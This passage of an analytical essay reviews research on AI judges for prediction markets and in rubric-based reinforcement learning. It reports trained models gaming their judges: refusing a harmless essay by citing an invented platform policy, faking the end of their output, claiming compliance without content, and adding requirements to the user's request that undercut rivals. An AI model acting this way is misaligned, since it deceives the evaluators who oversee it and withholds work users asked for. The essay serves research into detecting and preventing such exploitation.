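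| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Disagreed | Fully consistent across three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 27 questions | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 28 questions | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 31 questions | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 56 questions | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 74 questions | 86.1% |

The best results look impressive for disputed questions, but they may overstate the models' judgment. The researchers relied on the prompt to limit the models to information from before UMA's decision, so a model that found a report of the outcome could have repeated it.

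Some of the questions probably never went to a vote. Wen and colleagues required only one dispute per question, and the typical record they show has one dispute followed by a second proposal that stood. Such questions may be easier than those that went to a vote. The researchers don't report how many outcomes were Yes and how many were No, so readers can't tell how well a judge would have done by always giving the more common answer.

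The disagreements would be the most useful part for studying how judges read criteria, but Wen and colleagues don't analyse them. In DeepSeek's 27, the model may have chosen a different reading, found different evidence or made a mistake, or the voters may have been wrong. If a model had answered Yes on the Ukrainian mineral deal, it would have scored a point for matching a result that lobbying helped to produce. The study shows that models can often predict or reproduce UMA's outcomes. It does not test whether a bettor's argument could change the models' answers, because no bettor addressed them.

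In a second experiment, four models tried to predict from the rules and dates alone which questions people would later dispute. Half of the 1,098 questions had been disputed, and the models were right between 40% and 57% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that wording is not decisive and that disputes come mainly from events. I think wording and events matter together. Nobody would have disputed Kalshi's contradictory definition if Cardi B had walked on with a microphone. An ambiguity leads to a dispute only when the event is one the wording doesn't clearly cover, and nobody can tell from the rules whether that will happen.

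### Three judges on 1,189 questions

Kota tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 yes-or-no questions that Kalshi had already resolved, giving all three models the same search results. In one arrangement, the models answered independently and voted. In the other, each model also read the other two's reasoning and could then revise its answer.

Voting weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, slightly better than the best single model's 82.4%. Deliberation was right only 76.1% of the time. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

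The study's figures don't support that explanation. The models revised only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning. Of these revisions, 45 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 43 did the reverse, a net loss of two right answers. After deliberation, the three models' final answers were right 75.8% of the time on average, so their initial answers must have been right about 75.9% of the time. The same models averaged 82.0% when they worked alone, so nearly the whole gap existed before the models read each other's reasoning. A difference in the prompts might explain it, but the study does not establish the cause.

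The revisions show that discussion did not help. When a model changed its answer after reading the others' responses, it was about as likely to make a mistake as to correct one.

Better evidence supports Kota's proposal for human review. When all three independent judges agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. On the 563 questions where the judges agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time, with 12 errors. Kota suggests settling these questions automatically and sending the other 53% to people. The threshold for high confidence was the median confidence in the same dataset, so the rule still needs testing on new questions.

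Models can also agree on a wrong answer. One question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, which the rules clearly defined as the word appearing in the lyrics. One model answered No because it took "Star" to be the name of a performer. The other two answered No because they failed to find the word in the sources. The correct answer was Yes, so a rule that sent only disagreements to review would have missed the error.

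These accuracy figures, above 90% for sports and 58% for questions about companies, mostly measure whether judges can find out what happened. No one argued for a side in the study, and Kota acknowledges that it did not test planted sources. A misleading article that fooled two judges would produce a split and trigger a review, but one that fooled all three might not.

### Fixing the model and prompt in the contract

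a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes choosing the judge before anyone bets. Its author, Andrew Hall, is a political economist at Stanford who works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm with investments in digital assets. He also advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The proposal would give blockchains a larger role in prediction markets, so both author and publisher may benefit from its adoption. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, not to dismiss it.

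Under the proposal, whoever creates a contract specifies the criteria, the exact model version, the full prompt and the sources the model may use. All of this is recorded on a blockchain, where traders can read it before they bet. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

This would stop token holders from voting on their own bets, platforms from choosing a reading after seeing who would gain from it, and anyone from rewording the prompt until the answer suited them. Locking the rubric has the same advantages, but this approach locks the judge as well.

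Using an AI judge with a fixed prompt would not make the criteria any clearer. If Kalshi had put its contradictory rules into such a prompt, the model would have had to pick one of the two readings, and traders would not have known which unless they had tested similar cases. Hall responds that a judge needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can adjust their prices for its known tendencies. But he also complains that prices in today's disputes partly reflect guesses about how the process will rule, and the same would be true of prices adjusted for a model's tendencies.

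Predictability also favours people who can afford to run the model on thousands of invented cases. The creator of a contract could try many combinations of wording and model, then publish the one that suits a bet they plan to make. As with a compiled rubric, someone without a stake should therefore approve the final version. The contract should state how many times the model will run and how to combine the answers, because GPT-4o was fully consistent on only 64% of the disputed questions in the study by Wen and colleagues.

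The judge's sources can still be influenced. One Polymarket question depended on whether a respected institute's map showed Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. According to Astral Codex Ten, the map changed a few hours before the deadline to show a capture that had not happened. Polymarket paid out on Yes, and the institute called the edit unapproved. A fixed model reading the same map would probably have made the same mistake.

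If an AI judge searches the web, bettors can influence it without falsifying anything. Someone holding Yes contracts can publish an article arguing that dancing counts as performing, and the judge may find it. The Yes holder's argument about Cardi B is already online. Hall recommends using several varied sources, which makes a single false report less dangerous but gives bettors more places to publish arguments. Allowing only a few official sources would keep most arguments out, but then a late update can decide the bet. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, with the outcome depending on an official website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, the site changed on November 13, and traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost.

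Hall accepts that people will still have to decide what to do when a model is obviously wrong, but he doesn't say whether they could reverse a payout. If they can't, even an error as simple as a misread date will stand. But if they can, losing bettors will lobby them, and the winners may not be there to respond. The approach suggested for tender appeals would work here too: reviewers could correct factual errors but not change the model's interpretation, which traders had a chance to test before they bet.

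A company may withdraw its AI model before a long contract resolves. A question about an election in 2028, for example, needs a judge model that still runs in 2028. An open-weight model avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

### AI at the platforms in 2026

As of early December 2026, neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have given an AI judge the final decision. Kalshi comes closest, with an internal agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*, which summarises a Bloomberg interview from June, two employees each determine the outcome of a question, and Harrison checks whether their answers match the one it suggests. This could catch careless mistakes if the employees don't see the suggestion first.

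UMA has deployed a bot that looks up answers and can return "Too Early" when the evidence is insufficient. Kota puts its accuracy at about 90% in one passage and 78% in another. Disputed questions still go to the token holders. In October, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reported that Polymarket was testing a system that could connect to other ways of resolving questions. The article, which is labelled as having had no human review, did not mention an AI judge.

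Harrison also reviews draft contracts for ambiguous wording and suggests changes before trading starts, and this job may matter more for lobbying. Kalshi then waits an hour or two before opening a market and offers a bounty to users who find flaws. The bounty gives a trader who notices an ambiguity a reason to report it, but the trader could also make money by keeping quiet, betting on the overlooked reading and arguing for it later.

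## Training a model against a judge it can argue with

Training can teach a language model to exploit a loose grading criterion without the model first identifying it or anyone deciding to lobby. Training makes whatever wording the judge rewards more common, so a sentence that sways the judge can end up in nearly every answer.

### From verdicts to a reward

Developers train models with AI judges when no program can check the answers, as with medical advice. Software turns the judge's verdicts into one number, the reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, calculate it as

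reward = (weighted sum of the verdicts) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

In one example, a user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gets 9 points for direct advice on posture and strain and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it fails to say which symptoms need professional help. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer with only the posture advice would score (9 − 5) / 15 = 0.27. Also naming those symptoms would raise the score to 9 / 15 = 0.60.

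Under a common training method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer competes with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose seven of eight answers about the sore neck score 0.60. The eighth gives the same advice but falsely claims to have covered phone habits too, and the judge awards it the 6 points. Its reward is 1.00 and the group average is 0.65, so its advantage is about +2.6, compared with −0.4 for each of the others. The update reinforces the whole eighth answer, including the false claim. If the judge had refused the points, all eight answers would have tied and the model would have learned nothing from this prompt. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, replayed groups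 of answers recorded during training and found that removing one undeserved award can turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative.

The model usually isn't given the rubric during this process, and the reward alone can teach it to lobby the judge. It only has to produce a sentence that works once, by chance, in one of thousands of groups of responses.

### Refusals backed by an invented policy

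*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* offers the clearest case of a model learning to argue. In its experiments, a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 for following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Smaller models learned to judge from these scores. Each small judge then served as the training judge for three small language models, and gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

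Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, without reasoning first. Every model trained against these judges ended up with high marks from its training judge and low marks from the reference judge. Larger judges only delayed this. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour didn't prevent it. Neither did giving the training judge rubrics written by the reference judge, although the rubrics raised the agreement between the two judges on a fixed test from 0.878 to 0.897.

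Other small judges reasoned before scoring, in a style learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Models trained against the 4B and 8B versions also earned high scores from the reference judge. These scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. The researchers then read the answers, although such a rise would normally count as a success.

A Llama 3.1 8B model was trained against a 4B reasoning judge. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It marked its response as finished, commented that the refusal was correct, and set out an invented policy that prohibited exactly this request. The researchers checked 100 of the model's answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

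The reference judge gave this refusal 9 out of 9. In its written reasoning, it accepted the policy as real, concluded that a forbidden request deserves a refusal, and found nothing adversarial. The researchers had already put rules against manipulation in the judge's prompt. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern specifically, but the judge still missed it.

This example mixes three of the things a bidder can do. The invented policy misstates a fact, the false ending is a form of prompt injection, and the closing comments argue that the answer deserves its mark. It comes close to lobbying because of its effect on the standard. A refusal to write a harmless essay fails on any ordinary reading of "helpful" or "follows instructions", but it passes if following the instructions would break a rule. In its reasoning, the judge applied that new standard to the same answer.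 This is evidence that the judge changed how it read its criteria, but it comes only from the written reasoning for one published example, and such reasoning can be a rationalisation.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. On creative writing, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. On hard technical prompts, against a different competitor, it won only 39.1% of the time. The other two models trained in the same way scored lower on this benchmark.

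A second version of the experiment used a training judge that compared pairs of answers. The resulting model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It praised itself and faked the end of the text, and it also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and to mark down the competing answer for not meeting them.

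The rising scores do not show that reasoning judges are safer. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the reference scores of models trained against those judges fell, as they had with non-reasoning judges. The scores probably rose because the small judge had learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that fooled one also fooled the other. With the non-reasoning judges, the gap between the two scores at least revealed a problem, but a reference judge can do this only if it makes different mistakes from the training judge.

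### Answers that only claim to comply

Wang and colleagues trained small models on science questions using scores from a judge, Qwen3-32B. Before this training, each model got one of two warm starts from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In the first, the teacher wrote complete answers that would score well, and the small model learned to copy them. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers and learned, at each word, to match the probabilities the teacher gave to the possible next words.

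After 600 steps, the model that had copied complete answers scored 0.830. A phrase search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model wrote that the derivation was present, ran to at least 7,000 words and met the rubric. The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. The model with the other warm start wrote out formulas for the same prompt and scored 0.648.

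The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. It could no longer give credit for claims alone, and it had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The average score for all answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For the model with the second warm start, only 1.7% of answers were flagged, and the average fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

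The original scores had also stopped being useful for training in 41.2% of the groups, where all eight answers received full credit. The rubric-based advantages in those groups were all zero, so training would not have reinforced an answer that did include the derivation.

The teacher's instructions may explain the difference between the warm starts. It was told to maximise the score, so its answers may have included claims of compliance alongside real content. A student that copies whole answers would copy those claims too, and the judge's rewards would then make them more common. But when Wang and colleagues told the teacher only to write a complete answer, the student developed another shortcut, writing outlines of what an answer should discuss. One outline, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, got 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers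 as possible outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Claims of compliance persuade the judge that the required content is there, without reinterpreting "derives the partition function". They are easier to catch than an invented policy because a judge can look for the derivation, and Qwen3-32B did much better once its instructions required it to do so.

### Measuring how much new credit is wrong

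A developer needs to know when a rising reward has stopped meaning better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. They then check how many of these new credits a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejects:

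exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 10, 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects the ones worth 5 and 3, the rate is 8 / 20 = 40%. Because one vote from the panel is enough to uphold a credit, the rate tends to understate how much of the new credit is undeserved.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with two training judges. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% of both.

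| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models of 14B and 32B, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed about the same rise of 25 points.

Part of such a rise could occur without the model learning any new trick. If the judge makes 40 random errors per checkpoint and the model legitimately earns 60 new credits, the rate is 40%. Once the model has learned most of what it can and legitimately earns only 20, the same 40 errors make the rate 67%. So the rate alone doesn't prove that the model is getting better at exploiting the judge. But an outside test, HealthBench, does show that something went wrong. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by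 step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error. Three kinds came out almost equally common.

In 36.0% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only some of them. For example, if a tender criterion asked for the laboratory's name and the date of the tests, the judge would give full credit for the name alone. In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related concept, or just the right general topic, in place of what the criterion required.

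The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types hardly differed between judges, between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of grading against a rubric. This consistency also suggests that training mostly produced more of the errors the judge was already prone to.

### Generous judges and arguing models

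None of these three errors requires an argument in the answer. A judge that treats "and" as "or" is reading generously on its own. Fan and Yoon measured this leniency with 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. When GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met a given criterion and left the generic statements in place, GPT-4o mini still awarded the credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges awarded it in 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-4o mini's rate was therefore only about 11 percentage points lower when the required content was missing.

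In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The model's answer should ask where the patient lives. It only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit. That reading is defensible if the criterion is worded "considers the patient's location", but not if it is worded "asks for the patient's location". The model hasn't argued for the broad reading, but training will reward it for relying on one.

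| Source of the credit | What the answer contains | Does the standard change? |
|---|---|---|
| Generous reading | Part of the required content, or something close to it | The judge loosens it unprompted |
| Claim of compliance | A statement that the content is there | No, the judge gets a fact wrong |
| Invented policy | A rule under which the answer is right | Yes, the answer supplies the new one |
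| Added requirements | A stricter version of the user's request | Yes, to the rival's disadvantage |

Only the last two resemble lobbying over criteria, and the evidence for both comes from one paper. Most of the unearned credit that researchers have counted in rubric-based training comes from generous reading or false claims. A developer can get some idea of which problem a model has by removing sentences about the answer's own quality or the rules it falls under, then regrading. If the score collapses, the model was arguing, and if it stays high even though the content is still missing, the judge was generous. A clearer criterion helps against generosity but does little against a fake rule that seems to override it.

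### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to make the reward harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out some criteria at random. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that must hold together, and Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training. The table shows the effects each study measured. The models, tests and scales differ, so effect sizes are comparable only within a row.

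| Remedy | Measure | Ordinary procedure | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 65% at the end | 15–21% throughout |
| Regrading with quotations (Wang and colleagues) | Score of an already trained model, science | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Dropping half the criteria (Yang and colleagues) | Reference judge's score, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 |
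| Dropping half the criteria (Yang and colleagues) | Reference judge's score, science | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Grouping criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Appropriateness of medical answers | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Revising the rubric (Fan and Yoon) | Accuracy score on difficult medical conversations | 10.6 | 13.0 |

### Stronger judges and quoted support

Using a stronger judge reduces wrong credit most directly, but Yang and colleagues' reference judge was at least 20 times as expensive as their training judge, which is why developers train with weak ones. A judge that is strong in one study can also fail in another. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, also gave the invented policy 9 out of 9. The main runs in that study lasted about 475 steps, whereas the models that cited invented policies started to improve quickly only after 700 steps or more. The two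 set-ups differ in other ways too, but a good result in a short run doesn't guarantee one in a longer run.

A developer who can't afford a stronger judge can still estimate when to stop training, using a calculation that needs no second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric requires without being shown it. When the model was trained against the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end or nearly so.

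The large fall in the regrading experiment is a success because it exposes credit that the model hadn't earned. Nearly all of the fall came from the judge's new instructions, which brought the average down to 0.422 before software checked whether the quotations were adequate. The check lowered it by only another 0.018. But the regrading happened after training, so it doesn't show what the model would have learned to write if it had been trained against a judge that demanded quotations. As with the quotation rule in RULERS, a genuine quotation can still fail to prove the point.

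Wang and colleagues' final comparison gives another reason for caution. GPT-4o mini, also told to demand evidence, gave 0.815 to a 7B model with the first warm start and 0.829 to one with the second. That gap is far smaller than the one between 0.404 and 0.889. The comparison may have used different checkpoints, or GPT-4o mini may be a lenient judge. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, it wrongly credited science criteria in 19.8% of its verdicts under ordinary instructions.

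Fan and Yoon built a check for evidence into the training. Their judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Removing these checks from their full method lowered scores modestly, by 1.2 points on the difficult medical conversations and 2.6 on questions about dental X-rays.

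### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues observe that generic criteria such as "well-organised" recur across many prompts, so a model can earn those points every time by opening each answer with a tidy list. To prevent this, they remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earns points. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

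On average, this changes nothing about which answers win. If f is the share dropped, a point of advantage is worth 1 − f points in expectation, whatever earned it, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the common factor. The difference lies in the noise. For an answer whose lead over the group average on each criterion, multiplied by the criterion's weight, is d, the variance is

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of d² over the criteria)

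When f is 0.5, a 10-point lead on one criterion and 1-point leads on ten criteria are both worth 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the single lead and 1.6 for the ten smaller ones. Narrow tricks therefore give the model a noisier signal than broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The same arithmetic makes it harder to stop a model from arguing. An invented policy or a blanket claim of compliance can earn credit on every criterion at once, so it looks like broad improvement and gets the steadier signal. Nobody has tested dropout against such arguments, but there is little reason to expect it to help.

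Dropping some of the criteria during training slowed the damage from ordinary exploitation. On science questions with an 8B model, the reference judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points when none were. The share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further, since otherwise one copy often remains and rewards the same trick. The benefits in medicine were smaller, at most 3.0 points for any model size, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated one answer from another also did slightly worse, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

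Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout did. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5 but averaged 50.4 late in training, compared with 57.4 with dropout. A developer who ran the reference judge every 20 steps, as the researchers did, could have kept the version from the peak.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

When the score is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy, nonessential ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a parent who writes that a baby has a fever. The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

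The researchers measured the damage by scoring answers for appropriateness, using physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training. Ordinary rubric training of Qwen3 4B raised its score on the usual kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0.

Their remedy puts related criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose an urgent referral and three pieces of routine advice are worth 5 points each. An answer with all the routine advice but no referral gets 15 of 20 points under a weighted sum and none if the four criteria form a single group. If the model always includes the routine advice and gets the referral right 20% of the time, raising that to 30% adds an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points under the sum and 0.1 × 20 = 2 points under the group, so grouping makes the reward for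 this improvement four times as large.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness to 34.9. The full method, which rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list did about as well, at 36.7, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, and changing the weights didn't help.

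All of these results are still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers also trained a model only to copy good answers from the same dataset, without a judge, and it scored 66.3. Copying avoided the problem entirely for medical answers, but the model lost 5.1 points on a test of graduate-level science. Wang and colleagues found that copying can also prepare a model to exploit a judge later.

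Grouping criteria can increase the reward a model gets from lobbying, though the study didn't test this. With two groups of equal weight, each verdict decides half of the reward, so a model that sways one verdict gains much more than it would if thirty criteria were judged separately.

The same paper describes a check that a developer can run with little effort before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation subtracted 0.9. With groups and voiding conditions, the gain and the loss were both 2.2 points. Training on the weighted sum would clearly have encouraged a model to name more items without analysing them and to neglect the key recommendation.

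### Revising the rubric between stages

Fan and Yoon divide training into stages and keep the rubric fixed within each one. Between stages, a language model looks at recent answers and proposes clearer wording for a criterion that is causing trouble. The change takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more with a panel of reference judges on separate answers and a review confirms that the original requirement is intact. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. In one of their experiments, 45% of the HealthBench criteria changed at least once.

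With three base models, the full method beat ordinary training by 2.5 to 3.2 points on the difficult medical conversations. Keeping both the rubric's wording and its weights fixed lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 3.2 points, so most of the method's gain with that model depended on revising the rubric. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm that does not change the rubric, scored 13.3 with the same model, slightly above the full method's 13.0. Each result comes from a single training run.

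The revised rubric helped little by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final version from the start, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. They suggest that revising the rubric during training helps because the revisions match the errors the model is making at the time.

This is the closest training comes to amending a locked rubric between rounds, and it carries a similar risk. The model's answers determine which criteria get reworded, so a model that writes vaguely could make the criteria vaguer. Requiring every revision to preserve the original meaning guards against this if the reviewer, another language model, can tell when the meaning has changed.

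### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without it.

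On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Their overall rating fell by 1.0, and their average length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics help explain these changes, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead.

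*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes part of this diagnosis, since grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without adding anything to the rubric. The way the points combine therefore explains some of the loss, but omissions from the rubric could still explain much of the remaining two-thirds.

Suppose a tender rubric asks for independent tests, a full report and a named laboratory, but its writers didn't think to require that the tests be on the version the bidder is selling. A model trained on this rubric to write bids gains nothing by citing tests of the right version. A stronger judge will apply the incomplete rubric more faithfully, and the bid can supply a genuine quotation for every criterion. Randomly dropping criteria or grouping them doesn't add the missing one, and Fan and Yoon's revisions can't add it because they must preserve the original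 requirements. The voiding conditions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* can add a requirement, but only if whoever writes them thinks of it. Removing those conditions lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

Comparing answers without a rubric can reveal that something is missing, but the result depends on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers. On science, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1%. People who know the subject therefore have to read a sample of answers periodically during training and add a criterion for any fault they find that the rubric doesn't cover. In the experiment with the invented policy, the training judge, the reference judge and a public benchmark all gave high scores, and the researchers discovered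 the refusals only by reading the answers.

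## Testing how far a judge can be lobbied

Reading a sample of answers can reveal a problem only after it has appeared. Before letting an AI judge mark exams or bids, an operator needs to know how far an argument can shift the judge's reading of the criteria. The checks that operators usually run do not measure this.

### What ordinary validation misses

The usual check compares a judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts on a fixed set of examples. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ranked five grading methods by their average distance from expert grades. They encourage developers to validate a judge against experts before using it. A good result shows that the judge marks roughly as experts do when nobody is arguing with it.

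Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They object to raw agreement because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, which contains pairs of chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.51, although the model agreed with people 84.9% of the time. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. With the researchers' chance agreement rate of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, so correcting for chance explains only part of the gap. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

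Neither number is a good measure of how far a judge can be lobbied. If only 5% of the examples depend on a disputed reading, a judge could get all of those wrong and lose only five percentage points of agreement.

Repeatability can mislead too. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreeing with itself, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time when shown each pair in both orders. A judge that always accepted the bidder's argument would also be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues sensibly recommend correcting for chance, swapping positions, repeating each judgment at least three times and using at least two benchmarks, but these checks don't test how the judge responds to an argument.

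*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that another RAND team built to stress-test judges. The software rewrites a submission so that the verdict should change, or alters its layout, wording or length in ways that should not affect the verdict. It also repeats prompts and edits transcripts of AI agents at work, but none of its tests includes an advocate.

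The published trial used only 10 to 16 examples per benchmark. With ten examples, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points. The software also compares each verdict with an expected label, but a test of lobbying should compare it with the judge's own earlier verdict. On student essays, exact copies scored 37.5% on average and one kind of reformatted copy scored 52.5%, so the low scores can't all be due to formatting.

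### Changing the policy on purpose

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) came closer to testing how judges interpret criteria. The judges labelled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. All but one of the 516 changes were towards "safe", the correct direction under a more lenient policy.

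The researchers also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed. After they subtracted each judge's ordinary variation, three of the four small judges still changed 3.5% to 7.6% of their verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts.

GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, changed no more verdicts after rewording than when given the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its verdict changes were on clear cases after a harmless rewording. They do not correct that share for ordinary variation, which alone may explain it.

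No advocate took part, but a lobbying audit can borrow the human certification and the correction for ordinary variation.

### Collecting the cases

Each case in the audit needs a submission whose facts nobody disputes and a criterion with two defensible readings: a favourable one, on which the submission passes, and one on which it fails. The search for ambiguities described earlier will produce some of these cases, and the operator can invent more.

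Cases borrowed from existing datasets are a poor substitute. ASSEBench, the main dataset that Weng and colleagues used, has strict and lenient human labels for 1,476 agent records, but only about 150 of the records are ambiguous. Results also transfer badly between tasks. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 12.5% of its verdicts when challenged on a yes-or-no task about political answers and 83% on a five-point task about attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a second policy, the judge least affected by rewording in the first test became the most affected.

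Three people who know the subject should then confirm that both readings are defensible. They need to be able to mark both verdicts as acceptable, because forcing them to choose one would hide the ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by accounting for items with several correct ratings.

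If many raters are available, the disagreement score from Dong and colleagues helps to find suitable cases. With x for one rater's answer on their scale from 0 to 1, it splits into two parts:

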